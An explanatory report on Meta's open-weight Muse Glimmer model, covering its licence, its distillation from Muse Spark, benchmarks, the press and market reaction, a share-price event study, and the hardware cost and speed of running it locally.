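# Muse Glimmer's reception and the question of trust in Meta's local personal agents

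## What Muse Glimmer is and what Meta announced with it

Muse Glimmer is an artificial intelligence (AI) model that Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, released on 10 August 2026. It takes in text and images and produces text, and anyone can download it and run it on a single well-equipped home computer. Meta trained it to serve as the core of an agent, an AI system with authority to act for someone, for example by opening files or sending messages. Meta tells developers that an agent that manages a schedule, drafts replies and organises files "needs deep access to your context". If the model runs on the user's own machine, the user can grant that access without sending everything to a company's servers. But Meta's handling of personal data has drawn criticism for years, and it is an open question how far doubts about the company should extend to a model that runs without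 its involvement.

### Weights, the licence and the words "open source"

Muse Glimmer is an open-weight language model with about 29.6 billion parameters. Parameters, also called weights, are the numbers that make up most of a language model. Training adjusts them until the model predicts text well. They then stay fixed, and a fairly short program combines them with the user's input to compute a reply. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can charge for access, change the model or withdraw it. In an open-weight release, the company publishes the weights and cannot recall the copies people download. According to the model card, the document that accompanies the download, Meta released the weights at full precision, two quantised versions that store each weight in roughly four bits so that the model fits in a consumer graphics card's memory, an image encoder, and a small helper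 model that speeds up generation.

Meta released all of this under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that lets anyone, including companies, use, alter, sell and share the material, provided they keep the licence text and notices and mark the files they changed. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, called the licence "clean" and better than the "janky" terms of Llama, Meta's older family of open-weight models.

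Whether Muse Glimmer is "open source" is disputed. *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026), a launch-day post by Hugging Face, which hosts the download, uses the term in its headline. Dent (2026) put it in quotation marks in *Meta's 'open source' Muse Glimmer model can run on a single computer*. Meta uses both "open-source" and "open-weight". Open-source software comes with human-readable code, which lets a programmer see how the program works and rebuild it. Weights are more like the finished program, and nobody can tell from them what went into it. To rebuild Muse Glimmer, an outsider would need the training data, which the release does not include. The model card describes the data in one sentence, as publicly available material, data from third parties and "information from Meta's products and services", which outside vendors and Meta staff then curated. It does not specify which products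 the information came from, whose it was or how much was used.

Developers can still change the model without seeing its training data by training the published weights further on new examples, and Hugging Face supplied working instructions for doing so on one data-centre graphics card. People who want to use, adapt or share the model therefore have most of the freedoms of open source, but without the data they can't check what Meta taught it. "Open-weight" is the more accurate term because it doesn't imply that the training data is available.

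### How Meta made it from a larger model

Meta distilled Muse Glimmer from Muse Spark, a much larger model. Distillation means training a small "student" model to reproduce the outputs of a large "teacher". *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* (Kahn, 2026) reported that Muse Spark launched in April as the first model from Meta Superintelligence Labs, the research unit Meta had set up the year before.

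For example, suppose a training text contains the words "please find attached the invoice". In ordinary training, the student learns only that "invoice" came next. A teacher model provides a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). It might assign 60 per cent to "invoice", 15 to "receipt", 10 to "document" and almost nothing to "banana". A student that learns to match these probabilities can learn from one sentence that "invoice" and "receipt" appear in similar places.

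*Muse Glimmer 30B* (Abtahizadeh, Aghamelu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), Meta's technical report of 26 October, describes how Meta trained Muse Glimmer, the student, to imitate Muse Spark, the teacher. While Muse Spark was in training, Meta recorded its 256 highest scores at each position in the text. For the first 95 per cent of the student's basic training, the only objective was to bring its probabilities close to the teacher's, as measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence. In its usual form, this is the sum over all tokens of p × log(p/q), where p is the teacher's probability of a token and q is the student's. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they diverge. Muse Glimmer's vocabulary has 202,048 tokens, so recording only 256 scores leaves out a long tail of unlikely tokens and biases the student. To correct for that, Meta used the actual next token as the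 target for the last 5 per cent.

Later stages trained the model's behaviour. Meta collected complete runs in which Muse Spark had reasoned, used tools and finished tasks, kept those that scored above a threshold, and trained the student on them. It also generated practice material in simulated digital lives. Each had an invented person with 10 to 14 contacts, weeks of correspondence, a calendar and documents, plus mock email and messaging tools that returned data in the same format as real ones. Copying good runs gives the student no examples of what to do after its own mistakes, so in a further stage the student made its own attempts and the teacher supplied corrective probabilities for each token. Abtahizadeh and colleagues found that this stage consistently improved the results of the reinforcement learning that followed, in which the model earned rewards for completed tasks.

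Meta compared the finished model with two open-weight models of similar size, Google's Gemma4-31B and Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B. Muse Glimmer was strongest at choosing and calling tools, scoring 75.5 on the MCP Atlas test against 54.2 for Gemma and 62.5 for Qwen. It also led on the τ³-Banking tasks, though it scored only 23.5 against 15.1 and 16.7. It beat Gemma on every agent test in Meta's table, but Qwen was clearly better at operating a desktop computer (75.6 to 65.9 on OSWorld-Verified) and at command-line work (60.7 to 51.7 on TerminalBench 2.1). Qwen also led on the professional tasks of GDPval-AA (1141 to 953). Meta chose these tests. Raschka pointed out in *Muse Glimmer 30B Architecture Notes* that Muse Glimmer sits slightly behind Qwen3.6 on an independent composite index from Artificial Analysis. Meta's claim to "a new standard" for the size class holds for tool calling but is too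 broad for agent work in general.

### A chatbot, a model and an agent

A small-business owner might have a folder of unsorted invoices, one of them for goods that never arrived. She wants the folder sorted by month and an email sent to the supplier.

With a chatbot, she pastes in the invoices, gets back a suggested order and a draft email, and then moves the files and sends the email herself. The model underneath the chatbot is a file of weights that turns text (or, for Muse Glimmer, text and images) into more text, and it cannot open her folder on its own.

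To get an agent, she needs agent software, a program that gives the model tools, memory and permissions. OpenClaw and Hermes Agent are two such programs that Meta lists as compatible with Muse Glimmer. The software passes the model her request and a list of available tools, such as ones for reading files, moving files and sending email. The model outputs a request in a fixed format, say to read the first invoice. The software reads the file, adds its contents to the running text and calls the model again. The model may then output a request to move that file into the folder for March. These steps repeat until the folder is in order and the model outputs a request to email the supplier. Depending on its setup, the software sends the email at once or waits for the owner's approval. The agent consists of the model, the software and the permissions she has granted.

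Two people can download the same Muse Glimmer file and end up with agents that can do very different things. Meta trained the model to seek confirmation before irreversible actions, but in the model card it also recommends that developers add their own safeguards, such as human confirmation, and strongly advises against deploying the model by itself. The download is therefore only one component of an agent, and much of what people want to know about "Meta's local agent" depends on software that Meta did not write.

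The model does not have to run locally either. In its launch post, Hugging Face showed how to connect OpenClaw to a copy of Muse Glimmer on a rented server. In another demonstration in the same post, an agent searched for a quantised copy of its own model, downloaded it and started it on the user's computer. The rented server setup sends the invoices to a data centre, while the local one can keep them on the user's computer at least until the agent sends the email.

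### What else Meta announced on 10 August

Meta published an essay alongside Muse Glimmer. Meta also promised to open the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 "in the next few weeks", according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026). Muse Spark had been a closed model until then, available through Meta's website and app. The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* noted in April that it was Meta's first AI model without open weights.

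It took a little over nine. On 15 October Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced a downloadable model with 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are active for any one token. That page does not mention version 1.2, but a post by Meta's PyTorch team on the same day identifies the version in its title, *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026). Meta therefore kept the pledge, though later than the wording suggested. The published weights differ slightly from those of the August service because Meta gave them extra safety training to make misuse harder once the model runs outside Meta's safeguards.

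Muse Spark Open's new Muse Model License is also more restrictive than Muse Glimmer's Apache 2.0 licence. Riley (2026), in *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work*, explained that developers may adapt the model or build it into their software for free, but a company that sells it as a hosted service needs a separate agreement once its gross revenue passes $20 million over twelve months. Products must display a "Built with Muse Spark Open" label, and the licence prohibits military and critical-infrastructure uses. Apache 2.0 has none of these conditions. Meta also intends to keep a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, proprietary, as Kitson (2026) reported in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*.

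The essay, *The Future is for Everyone*, is signed by Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, and runs to more than 6,000 words. Zuckerberg argues that because people's values conflict, no single superintelligence (an AI far beyond human ability) could be benevolent to everyone; it would have to rank some people's values above others'. He therefore wants safety to come from competing powers that check one another, as it does in democracies. His main example is a superintelligent lawyer. He argues that if only one person had such a lawyer, that person could win cases that deserved to fail, but if everyone had one, the courts would be fairer than they are today. He applies the same reasoning to business and cybersecurity, and concludes that the best course is to spread superintelligence as widely as possible.

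This argument fits a lawsuit, where both parties use the same tools under a judge, better than it fits a pathogen, because the victim's AI does not stop an infection. Zuckerberg concedes part of this. On biological risk he calls for "additional humility", and he wants governments to control dangerous materials and approve treatments faster. He also writes that society must make sure defenders always have more power and resources than attackers. This principle differs from equal access for all, and the essay's argument depends on both.

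The second part of the argument concerns trust and "alignment", AI researchers' term for the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals it should. Zuckerberg uses the word to mean that an agent shares its user's goals rather than its maker's, within legal and safety limits. He reasons that people will not hand sensitive tasks to agents they distrust, so if billions of people come to use personal agents, the alignment problem will have been solved. This works only if distrust reliably keeps people from using agents. If people also adopt products out of habit, or because their friends use them, a billion users would be poor evidence that an agent serves them.

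Zuckerberg promises that everyone will have "an exceptionally capable personal agent". It will work around the clock on its owner's health, finances, career and relationships, and be reachable from any device, including glasses. His own agent, he writes, watches him exercise and gives feedback, and it plans the recipes he and his daughter bake at weekends. He says Meta will offer free versions to billions of people, auction additional computing power, and build a private mode in which even Meta cannot see the user's information. Meta's board, he adds, will approve the safety criteria for releasing models and review whether each release meets them.

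The essay names neither Muse Glimmer nor Muse Spark, and it commits Meta only to releasing "some" open models "soon". The free tiers and auctions for computing power belong to a service that Meta operates, and in September Meta also launched a consumer agent called Muse. Muse Glimmer, Muse Spark and Muse therefore have nearly the same name but route personal data differently. *Meta's latest AI model wants to live on your PC* (Oberoi, 2026) describes how a cloud model requires the prompt and its associated data to be sent from the device to a server, which returns a response. An on-device model doesn't need to send that data to a server.

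| | What it is | Who runs it | Where the user's data goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Glimmer | Open-weight model of 30 billion parameters | Whoever downloads it, or a hosting company of their choice | Stays on the device if the model runs there, apart from anything the agent software sends out; otherwise to the host |
| Muse Spark | Larger model, closed at its launch in April 2026, with an open-weight version since October | Meta, on its website and in its app; hosting companies or owners of powerful machines for the open version | To Meta; with the open version, to the chosen host, or nowhere if the user runs it at home |
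| Muse | Meta's consumer agent, launched in September 2026 | Meta | Presumably to Meta's servers, as with other hosted services |

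## How the press, developers and the stock market responded

Press accounts of 10 August differ mainly in whether they focused on the small model, Zuckerberg's very long essay or the list of corporate promises. This matters for the question of trust because Meta would run the agent described in the essay, and a journalist's doubts about that agent do not automatically apply to a model that runs on a user's own computer.

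### What the press took the story to be

Reuters' *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026) focused mainly on competition with China. Reuters reported that Zuckerberg wanted the US government to lower barriers for open models, and that Chinese companies were in the lead, with their best open-weight models (Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and DeepSeek's V4-Flash) rivalling top American systems. It also linked the growing interest in open weights to businesses' rising AI bills and to recent security incidents involving models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta.

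Muse Glimmer is only loosely part of this story, because it is built for a home computer and does not compete with the largest Chinese models. In its own size class, Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B beat it on several of the tests that Meta chose. Muse Spark Open, released two months later, did change the American position. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, judged it the strongest American open model "by quite some margin". Excluding Muse Spark Open and Beam, a model from the American company Reflection, Lambert counted more than 20 Chinese open-weight models ahead of the best Western ones. The two releases reduced the gap between the best American and Chinese models by roughly half.

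Axios' *Zuckerberg: AI's biggest risk is one entity with too much control* was mostly about the essay, which it called a manifesto. Zuckerberg told Axios in an interview that centralisation worried him more than any of the specific risks other people talk about. The article mentioned Muse Glimmer late, describing it and the promised Muse Spark 1.2 as "the largest American open-source models". That cannot be right about Muse Glimmer, which is smaller than the 405-billion-parameter version of Meta's own Llama 3.1 from 2024.

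The Guardian read the same essay as a case against regulation, judging by *Zuckerberg Essay Defends Open-Weight AI, Opposes Regulation* (2026), The AI Wire's summary of the newspaper's article. The summary includes the criticism that Zuckerberg offered few specifics about safety testing, data centres or jobs. This seems fair, but "opposes regulation" is too broad. Zuckerberg objects to rules that would delay American releases, even by a month, but he agreed that companies should share technical staff and unfinished models with the government for security testing.

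In its headline, Ars Technica called the announcements "another reboot" of a struggling AI strategy. That is partly fair, since Meta gave away Llama, kept Muse Spark closed in April and returned to open weights in August. But Axios had reported in April that Meta would resume open releases, so the August release looks more like a planned step than a change of mind. By the end of the month, Siegler (2026), in *Meta’s Complicated AI Context*, saw "a lot of positive buzz" around Meta's AI and was impressed by how quickly the company had recovered. Siegler remained sceptical because Meta has had trouble building popular products when it can't buy them. This scepticism is also based on Meta's record, but it concerns the company's competence, not its handling of personal data.

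The consumer technology press presented Muse Glimmer as a model people could run on their own PCs. Dent noted in the Engadget headline that it runs on a single computer, and Oberoi explained at Android Authority that it works without an internet connection and that users no longer have to trust a company with every request. Oberoi considered it special partly because earlier on-device models, including Google's Gemma 4, were "extremely lightweight". Some are, at two to four billion parameters, but Gemma 4 also comes in the 31-billion-parameter version that Meta used for comparison. Muse Glimmer was more distinctive for its agent training than for its size.

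Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model with open Muse Spark 1.2* describes Muse Glimmer as "far more interesting" than Zuckerberg's manifesto, because many companies and individuals want to run models locally for privacy and control over their data. Its analyst, a self-described cynic, suspected that Zuckerberg wanted to join the other AI executives who publish long essays.

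Fortune focused mainly on trust in Meta. In *Zuckerberg's vision for an AI assistant is far more intimate than ChatGPT*, Osmonbekov (2026) wrote that Meta was asking people to let a permanently running agent see how they sleep, how they exercise and what their children do at home, while the company was still struggling to convince regulators that it could handle far less sensitive information. Osmonbekov recalled the Cambridge Analytica affair, in which a political consultancy improperly obtained the data of up to 87 million Facebook users, and a US government inquiry into how Meta and six other companies protect children who use chatbots as companions. Sherry Turkle, the founding director of a Massachusetts Institute of Technology initiative on technology and the self, raised an objection that would apply to any company's agent when she asked what the AI was doing for Zuckerberg's daughter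 that a loving father couldn't do or wouldn't want to. An Irish Times columnist asked whether scepticism about Meta would limit the company in personalised AI.

Osmonbekov explains why someone might refuse to give Meta's agent their data but does not mention Muse Glimmer. Oberoi explains that a local model keeps requests away from the company behind it, without mentioning Meta's record. Neither asks whether someone who doubts Meta should accept a local model from the company.

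### What developers made of it

Developers mostly judged the model file itself. Hugging Face welcomed Meta back as "the OGs of open source LLMs", meaning the originals. It had also worked with Meta so that Muse Glimmer would run from the first day in widely used programs, including llama.cpp, which runs quantised models on home computers, and vLLM, which serves a model to many users at once. This preparation mattered because such programs often need changes before people can use a new design. Hugging Face's welcome was not an independent verdict, however, because the company helped prepare the launch, rents out servers on which the model can run, and gave benchmark scores "as published".

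On 23 August, thirteen days after the release, the *Muse Glimmer 30B* page on Hugging Face showed about 521,000 downloads and 1,760 likes. The average of about 40,000 downloads a day indicates real interest. However, the total is not the number of people who downloaded the model, because one developer may download it several times and an automated system can add to the total each time it starts a new copy on a rented server.

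The 521,000 downloads are also of the full-precision weights, which Meta's note on the page recommends for fine-tuning and research. These weights need more than 55 gigabytes of memory, far more than a consumer graphics card has. People who run the model at home are more likely to choose the quantised files, which Meta lists separately. The download count is therefore a poor measure of how many people use Muse Glimmer as a local agent.

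On launch day, Willison tried a quantised version of 18.16 gigabytes on a computer with 128 gigabytes of memory. Willison usually tests new models by asking for a drawing of a pelican. This one drew all the parts but left them "pretty jumbled together". In a test closer to agent work, Willison connected the model to a coding agent, gave it the source code of a program called Datasette, and asked how the program checks users' identities. The model made a long series of tool calls to explore the code before it answered. It also described a photograph in detail, identifying two brown pelicans on a rocky shore with several smaller birds around them.

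Willison published the last two answers without grading them, and he tried each task only once, so the trial does not measure how often the model succeeds. It does show that an outsider could run Muse Glimmer as an agent on a personal computer within hours of its release, using software that Meta did not write. Willison also liked the model's size, because a machine with 32 gigabytes of memory would still have room for other applications.

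Raschka looked at the design a day later and found one limitation that matters for agents. Muse Glimmer's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, is about 131,000 tokens, half what Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4 support. Raschka thought this reasonable but on the short side. When an agent works through a large folder of invoices, a smaller window fills sooner, and the software then has to drop or summarise earlier material. A detail from the first invoice may be lost by the time the agent reaches the last.

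Within that window, the model seems to handle long text well. Hugging Face reprinted scores of 80.0 for Muse Glimmer, 73.3 for Qwen and 68.3 for Gemma on AA-LCR, a test of reasoning over long documents.

Raschka also explained that the fair comparison is with Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B, because both it and Muse Glimmer are dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. Alibaba also offers a mixture-of-experts Qwen3.6 with about 30 billion parameters, but it uses only about three billion of them for each token and so needs much less computation. Muse Glimmer and Qwen3.6-27B are nearly level in coding. Muse Glimmer scored 51.2 to Qwen's 50.2 on SWE-Bench Pro and 76.0 to 77.2 on SWE-Bench Verified, both of which test how well a model fixes problems in real software. A developer who switched from Qwen would get better tool calling, worse desktop operation and about the same coding performance.

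Willison's only complaint about Meta's past was about the Llama licences, and the new licence resolved it. This is weak evidence that developers trust Meta, because someone who downloads the weights and chooses the surrounding software depends on Meta for the quality of the weights but much less on how the company behaves afterwards.

### The 1 per cent rise before the market opened

Reuters reported that Meta's shares were up 1 per cent in premarket trading on 10 August, after falling about 10 per cent since the start of the year. The S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American companies, was up 13.3 per cent for the year at that day's close, according to La Nación's *How major US stock indexes fared Monday 8/10/2026* (2026). Meta had trailed the market by more than 20 percentage points.

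The Reuters story appeared at 7:18, during US premarket trading, which runs from 4:00 to 9:30 in the morning, New York time, before the main session from 9:30 to 16:00 (Twelve Data, *Historical data*). Few people trade that early. In one session in early November, Meta's premarket volume was 412,220 shares, under 3 per cent of the day's 15.71 million (Investing.com, *Meta Platforms Inc (META)*).

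Few orders are waiting in premarket trading, so a fairly small purchase can use up the shares on offer at the current price, and the next buyer has to pay more. Investors with large positions often wait for the main session, when they can trade in quantity, and their orders may reverse the early move. A 1 per cent premarket rise is therefore a poor guide to what Meta's shareholders as a whole thought of the news.

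The rise probably did not grow much during the day. TradingKey's *Today's Market Recap* covered the "Magnificent Seven", a group of very large American technology companies that includes Meta. It named Microsoft and Amazon as the members that gained more than 1 per cent, and Nvidia and Apple as those that fell most. Ringside's *Post-Bell · Aug 10* (2026) reported that Apple fell 1.62 per cent. If the recap left out no company, Meta closed somewhere between a loss of about 1.6 per cent and a gain of 1 per cent. A fund of communication companies, in which Meta is one of the largest holdings, rose 0.52 per cent. That is consistent with a small gain for Meta, but other companies in the fund could also have caused the rise.

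### Why investors were worried about spending

Less than two weeks before the release, Meta had reported results that showed why its shares were lagging. According to the brokerage Webull, quarterly revenue rose 28 per cent to $60.8 billion, more than analysts had expected, but adjusted earnings were $6.18 a share, below the $7.13 they had forecast. Meta also raised the lower end of its planned capital expenditure for 2026, which is largely spending on data centres and the chips in them, making the range $130 billion to $145 billion. The shares tumbled after the report. Osmonbekov noted that free cash flow, the cash left over after running costs and investment, had dropped 91 per cent to $784 million.

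A free model does little to answer shareholders' concern about what the data centres will bring in. Meta earns nothing when people run Muse Glimmer on their own computers. It doesn't bear the computing cost either, but that is a small consolation to shareholders. Any return would have to be indirect, for instance if developers who begin with the free model later pay for a larger one. Insider Monkey's *Meta (META) Unveils Muse Glimmer as Open-Source AI Spending Debate Intensifies* mentioned the release and the debate over AI spending together in its headline.

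In a remark to the Associated Press that Osmonbekov quoted, Minda Smiley, an analyst at the research firm eMarketer, contrasted the optimism of Zuckerberg's essays with growing public anger at social media companies over claims that they have harmed and addicted children. Smiley thought this contrast could make it harder for Meta to build credibility in AI, where it was already behind.

Worry about AI spending rose and fell across the industry in the days after the release. On 11 August shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell 3.6 per cent. *Closing Look* (cappnotes, 2026) attributed the fall to pressure over heavy capital spending. That evening CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, disclosed a $21 billion expansion of its business with Meta. Two days later Meta's shares rose 2.8 per cent. *S&P 500 notches record-high close as rate-hike worries ease* (Reuters, 2026)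 attributed that day's market record to technology shares and mild inflation figures, and said strong forecasts from companies such as Microsoft and Amazon had reduced concern about spending in recent weeks.

Most analysts who follow Meta seem to have accepted its spending. In October the company raised the lower end of its spending range again, to $135 billion. In early November *Meta Platforms Inc (META)* still showed 54 of 61 analysts recommending the shares, with an average price target of $850 against a share price of $610.

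The market's response to Muse, the consumer agent Meta launched in September, looks quite different from its response to Muse Glimmer. In *Meta Rises 6% as Muse AI Agent Arrives With Paid Subscription Tiers*, Moadel (2026) reported the rise in Meta's shares eleven minutes before the main session opened on 9 September. Moadel wrote that traders were asking whether a consumer subscription could justify one of the largest capital budgets in the history of technology. A subscription at least brings in revenue that investors can set against that budget.

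### Testing whether the release moved the price

Economists use a method called an event study to separate the effect of a company's news from the general movement of the market. They first take the daily returns (percentage changes in price) of the share and of a market index over a period before the event, often several months, and fit a straight line to them. The slope of the line is called beta. If beta is 1.25, the share tends to rise 1.25 per cent on a day when the market rises 1 per cent. The line then supplies a prediction for the day of the event, and whatever it fails to predict is the abnormal return:

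abnormal return = actual return − (alpha + beta × market return)

Alpha is the share's average daily return when the market does not move. It is usually close to zero, so the calculations below leave it out. The last step is to compare the abnormal return with its standard deviation, which measures how far the share's return typically lies from the line on ordinary days. By convention, researchers start to take a result seriously at about two standard deviations.

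Google Finance's *Meta Platforms Inc* listed Meta's beta as 1.25 in September 2026. The S&P 500 fell 0.06 per cent on 10 August, so Meta's predicted return was 1.25 × −0.06, or about −0.08 per cent. If Meta kept its premarket gain of 1 per cent until the close, its abnormal return would be 1 − (−0.08), or about 1.1 per cent. Assuming a standard deviation of 2 per cent for illustration, that is slightly over half a standard deviation. If returns follow a bell curve, abnormal returns at least that large, up or down, occur on more than half of ordinary days.

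The choice of beta hardly matters because the market barely moved. Any value between 0.5 and 2 gives a predicted change in Meta's share price within about a tenth of a percentage point of zero. The standard deviation matters more, but it would have to be near 0.5 per cent for a 1 per cent rise to stand out, and Meta's shares were much more volatile than that. The same rough calculation for other days in August shows how volatile they were.

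| Date | Meta | S&P 500 | Abnormal return | Main news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 August | +6.02% | +1.5% | +4.1% | Rally in large technology companies |
| 10 August | +1% (premarket) | −0.06% | +1.1%, if the gain lasted | Muse Glimmer, the essay and other announcements |
| 13 August | +2.8% | At least +0.12% | At most +2.7% | Mild inflation figures and a market record |
| 17 August, 2:43 p.m. | −3.8% | −0.4% | −3.3% | Court case due to begin the next day |

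The index figure for 13 August is a minimum, because to set a record the index had to pass the 7,757.64 it had reached on 7 August. CommBank's *Wall Street ends mixed as optimism on AI shares returns* (2026) gave the 12 August close as 7,748.50.

Only the rise on 3 August was larger than two standard deviations, at 2 per cent each, and it came a week before the release. Briefing.com's *Stock Market Update* described it as part of a rebound from the lowest prices in months. The fall on 17 August was three times the size of the supposed Muse Glimmer effect. The Motley Fool's *Why Meta Platforms Stock Is Falling Today* (2026) linked it to a case brought by the attorneys general of 29 states, who alleged that Meta knowingly fostered addictive behaviour in children and teenagers.

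Even a large abnormal return on 10 August could not have isolated the model's effect. Meta published the essay the same day, promised to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, proposed a private mode for agents and gave its board a role in approving safety criteria. It also launched a $1 billion fund for American communities where it owns and operates data centres, to support teachers, emergency workers, and energy and water infrastructure. An investor might have seen the fund as a cost, or as a cheap way to reduce local opposition to construction. A daily return combines investors' responses to all of these announcements. Intraday prices could help separate those responses if Meta had spaced the announcements hours apart, but Axios reported them together.

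Some of the news was also already known. An April report had covered open releases, and, as Osmonbekov pointed out, Zuckerberg had made nearly the same argument in the Wall Street Journal on 28 July. Investors who expected an open model had already taken it into account, and an event study measures only their reaction to what surprises them on the day.

### What a share price could reveal about trust

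A share price depends on what investors expect a company to earn. Meta was worth about $1.5 trillion in early August, so a lasting 1 per cent rise in its share price would mean that investors valued its future profits about $15 billion more highly. Users' trust affects the share price only if it changes those profits, as it could if people refused to connect their email to Meta's agent or cancelled their subscriptions.

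The connection between Meta's share price and people's trust in the company is especially weak for Muse Glimmer. Distrust of Meta may lead one person to run the model offline and another to refuse to download it. Neither brings the company revenue, so the share price doesn't reflect the difference. A high share price also doesn't show that users are content, since a company can earn a great deal from people who dislike it but keep using its services.

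Distrust can also affect the share price through lawsuits. The fall before the states' case fits this explanation, and Meta's October results included a $9.9 billion charge for a legal settlement. But such a fall reflects the damages and restrictions investors expect, which may have little to do with whether people would let an agent read their messages. A better test would be a day when the only news was that Meta had misused data from its own agent. A large negative abnormal return would suggest that investors expected the episode to be costly, though it wouldn't show whether they expected users to leave or regulators to act.

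## What a local agent costs compared with a cloud service

Reuters noted that open-weight models appeal to businesses worried about "ballooning AI bills" because they typically cost less than the leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic. AMD, which makes processors and graphics cards, claimed that people can "save on token bills" by running Muse Glimmer on their own hardware. But a business can also cut its bill by renting an open-weight model from a hosting company, without buying hardware. A local agent therefore has a cost advantage only if it is cheaper than a rented copy of the same model, as well as the more expensive closed models.

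The cost of a local agent consists of the machine, its electricity, and the work lost when a small model fails at something a larger one would have managed. For most people, the machine is by far the largest part, and its price depends mainly on how much fast memory the model needs.

### How much memory the model needs

About 27.8 billion of Muse Glimmer's 29.6 billion parameters are for text, and the other 1.8 billion or so belong to the image encoder. Each parameter takes up 16 bits, or two bytes, at full precision, so the text model alone needs about 56 gigabytes of memory. Nvidia's RTX 5090, the most powerful consumer graphics card, has 32 gigabytes, which is too little to hold it.

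Quantisation shrinks the file by rounding the weights. Suppose the 32 weights in a block all lie between −0.8 and 0.7. Four bits can represent 16 values, so the file can store each weight as a whole number from −8 to 7, along with a single step size of 0.1 for the whole block. A weight of 0.234 is stored as 2, which the program reads back as 0.2. The step size takes 16 bits, or half a bit per weight, so the total is 4.5 bits per weight.

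Meta's smaller quantised file is 16.8 gigabytes, or about 4.8 bits per weight (16.8 × 8 ÷ 27.8). The average is above 4.5 because this kind of file keeps some of the more sensitive weights at higher precision. The larger file is 19.7 gigabytes, or about 5.7 bits per weight.

Meta compared both files with the full-precision model on 15 common benchmarks. Average accuracy fell by 1.0 per cent with the smaller file, which Meta intends for 24-gigabyte hardware, and by 0.2 per cent with the larger one, intended for 32 gigabytes. These losses are small for a file less than a third of the original size, but the average may include a larger loss on one benchmark. A slightly higher error rate also matters more in a fifty-step task than in a single question.

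Besides the model's weights, the computer's memory has to hold the KV cache, in which each layer of the model stores two sets of numbers, called keys and values, for every token processed so far. Without this cache, the model would have to process the whole text again for each new word. In Muse Glimmer, each layer stores 512 numbers of two bytes each, or one kibibyte (1,024 bytes), per token. The model has 52 layers, which gives the 52 kibibytes per token that Raschka listed, compared with 64 for Qwen3.6-27B and 840 for Gemma 4 31B.

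At 1,024 bytes per token in each layer, a full window of 131,072 tokens would take up about 7 gigabytes if all 52 layers kept every token. But three out of every four layers look back only 2,048 tokens and can discard anything older. The 13 layers that keep the full window need 13 × 1,024 × 131,072 bytes, or 1.74 gigabytes, and the other 39 add less than 0.1 gigabytes. The total agrees with the minimum of about 1.8 gigabytes in Artificial Analysis' *Muse Glimmer* (2026), a launch-day review by a company that tests AI models.

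Adding the image encoder (1.4 gigabytes) and the small helper model that speeds up generation (1.6 gigabytes) brings the total to 21.6 gigabytes. That barely fits on a 24-gigabyte card, because the software also needs memory. AtomicChat's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, the page for another compressed version of the model, reports 24.6 gigabytes for a similar combination with a much shorter context window. A buyer who wants images, long documents and full speed would be safer with 32 gigabytes.

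### How fast it runs

The computer has to read nearly all of the text model's weights from memory to produce each token. Meta measured 74.9 tokens a second on an RTX 5090 with the 16.8-gigabyte file, so the card was reading about 1,260 gigabytes a second. When a local model serves one person, memory speed therefore limits it more than processing power does.

The helper model, or drafter, lets the computer produce more tokens from each reading. It predicts the next 16 tokens at once, and the main model checks them in a single pass, keeps the predictions up to the first wrong one and corrects that one. If the first three are right, the computer produces four tokens in little more time than it needs for one. The main model accepts or replaces every token, so the drafter doesn't lower the quality of the text.

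In Meta's tests, the drafter raised speed on the RTX 5090 from 74.9 to 233.4 tokens a second. It raised speed from 23.7 to 37.8 on a MacBook with Apple's M4 Max chip, and from 26.6 to 50.2 with the newer M5 Max. Meta averaged these figures over a varied set of prompts, running one request at a time and having the model always choose its most probable next token. For actual use, Meta recommends a setting that sometimes picks less probable tokens. Those are harder to guess, so the drafter probably helps somewhat less in practice.

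Other tests on the RTX 5090 gave conflicting results. LMSYS's *SGLang Adds Day-0 Support for Muse Glimmer* (2026) reports 236 tokens a second with the drafter, but LMSYS was a launch partner. Over nine prompts, AtomicChat measured only 39.6 tokens a second without the drafter and 71.8 with it. AtomicChat used a different compressed file, which may explain part of the gap. Poor guesses by the drafter cannot fully explain it, because AtomicChat's speed without the drafter was also about half of Meta's.

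Morishige, an engineer at the Japanese company Classmethod, tested the model on a DGX Spark, Nvidia's small desktop computer for AI work, with 128 gigabytes of memory. In *I tried running Meta's open-weight Muse Glimmer 30B on DGX Spark*, Morishige (2026) reported about 11 to 12 tokens a second without the drafter and 22 to 24 with it, depending on the software.

| Machine | Tested by | Tokens a second without drafter | With drafter |
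|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 | Meta | 74.9 | 233.4 |
| RTX 5090 | LMSYS | not given | 236 |
| RTX 5090 | AtomicChat | 39.6 | 71.8 |
| Radeon AI PRO R9700 workstation card | AMD | not given | up to 53 |
| MacBook, M5 Max | Meta | 26.6 | 50.2 |
| MacBook, M4 Max | Meta | 23.7 | 37.8 |
| Ryzen AI Max+ 395 processor | AMD | not given | up to 24 |
| DGX Spark | Morishige | 11.2 to 11.7 | 21.6 to 23.7 |

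None of these is an ordinary laptop. A laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory cannot hold even the smaller file. One with 32 gigabytes can, but its memory typically delivers around 100 gigabytes a second, which allows about six tokens a second at best without the drafter (100 ÷ 16.8).

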